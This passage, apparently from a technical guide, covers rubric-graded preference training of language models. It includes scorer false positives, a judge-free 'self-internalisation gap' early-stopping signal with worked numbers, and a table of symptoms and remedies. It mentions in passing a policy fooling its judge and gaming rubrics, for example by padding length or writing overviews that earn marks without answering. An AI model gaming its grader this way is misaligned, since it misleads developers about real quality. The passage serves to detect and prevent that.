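Across 15 benchmarks, the method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average by 4.7 points. It outperformed online training that checked only final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. Yu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same benchmarks, so the reported averages are probably somewhat high. In separate checks of the scorer, using programs and hiding information reduced false positives.

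These changes can carry over to DPO because they concern how the scorer grades individual answers. The developer has to write or generate the checking rules and decide which criteria are essential. Wrongly labelling a criterion as essential could exclude many good answers.

### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping would have helped more than dropout in the science run, but finding the peak took repeated grading by an expensive judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the **self-internalisation gap**, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions. At each checkpoint, the developer takes these steps:

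1. Put each test prompt's rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of each answer, with the rubric still in the instructions.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, then take the mean over all answers and prompts.

Suppose the averages are −0.90 with the rubric and −1.10 without it. The gap is −0.20, so a typical token is about 82% as likely without the rubric as with it. If the gap at a later checkpoint is −0.05, that rises to 95%, and the policy has learned to write much as it would if it could read the rubric. If the gap then widens to −0.08 and stays there, the policy has probably stopped improving, and the developer should go back to the checkpoint where the gap was closest to zero.

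In the four GRPO runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

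The signal works without a judge, so a policy can't improve it by fooling one. But it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept improving almost to the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. Each configuration had only one training run.

A developer could also calculate the gap for DPO checkpoints. With 300 prompts, this takes 3,000 sampled answers and two probability calculations per answer. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the gap with DPO, so the developer would need to compare it with a trusted measure at first. The developer would also need to save checkpoints often, because a DPO run may last only about 100 updates.

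### Choosing a first remedy

The table also includes remedies from earlier stages of the work, such as length filters, program checks and the criterion that rewards a direct answer.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises, but readers prefer the old answers | The rubric leaves out something important | Revise the rubric until expert answers outscore the policy's |
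| Most answers get nearly full marks | The criteria are too easy | Add criteria that separate the two best answers |
| A stronger judge rejects much of the new credit | The training judge makes false positives | Use program checks where possible, and a better judge elsewhere |
| Answers grow longer without improving | Longer answers win too many pairs | Filter or balance the pairs by length |
| The policy writes overviews instead of answers | The criteria reward mentioning a topic | Make a direct answer an essential criterion |
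| A pair's label changes when one criterion is dropped | The label depends on too little evidence | Discard the pair or use a soft label |
| Quality peaks early and then falls | Training continues for too long | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then try a larger β or IPO |
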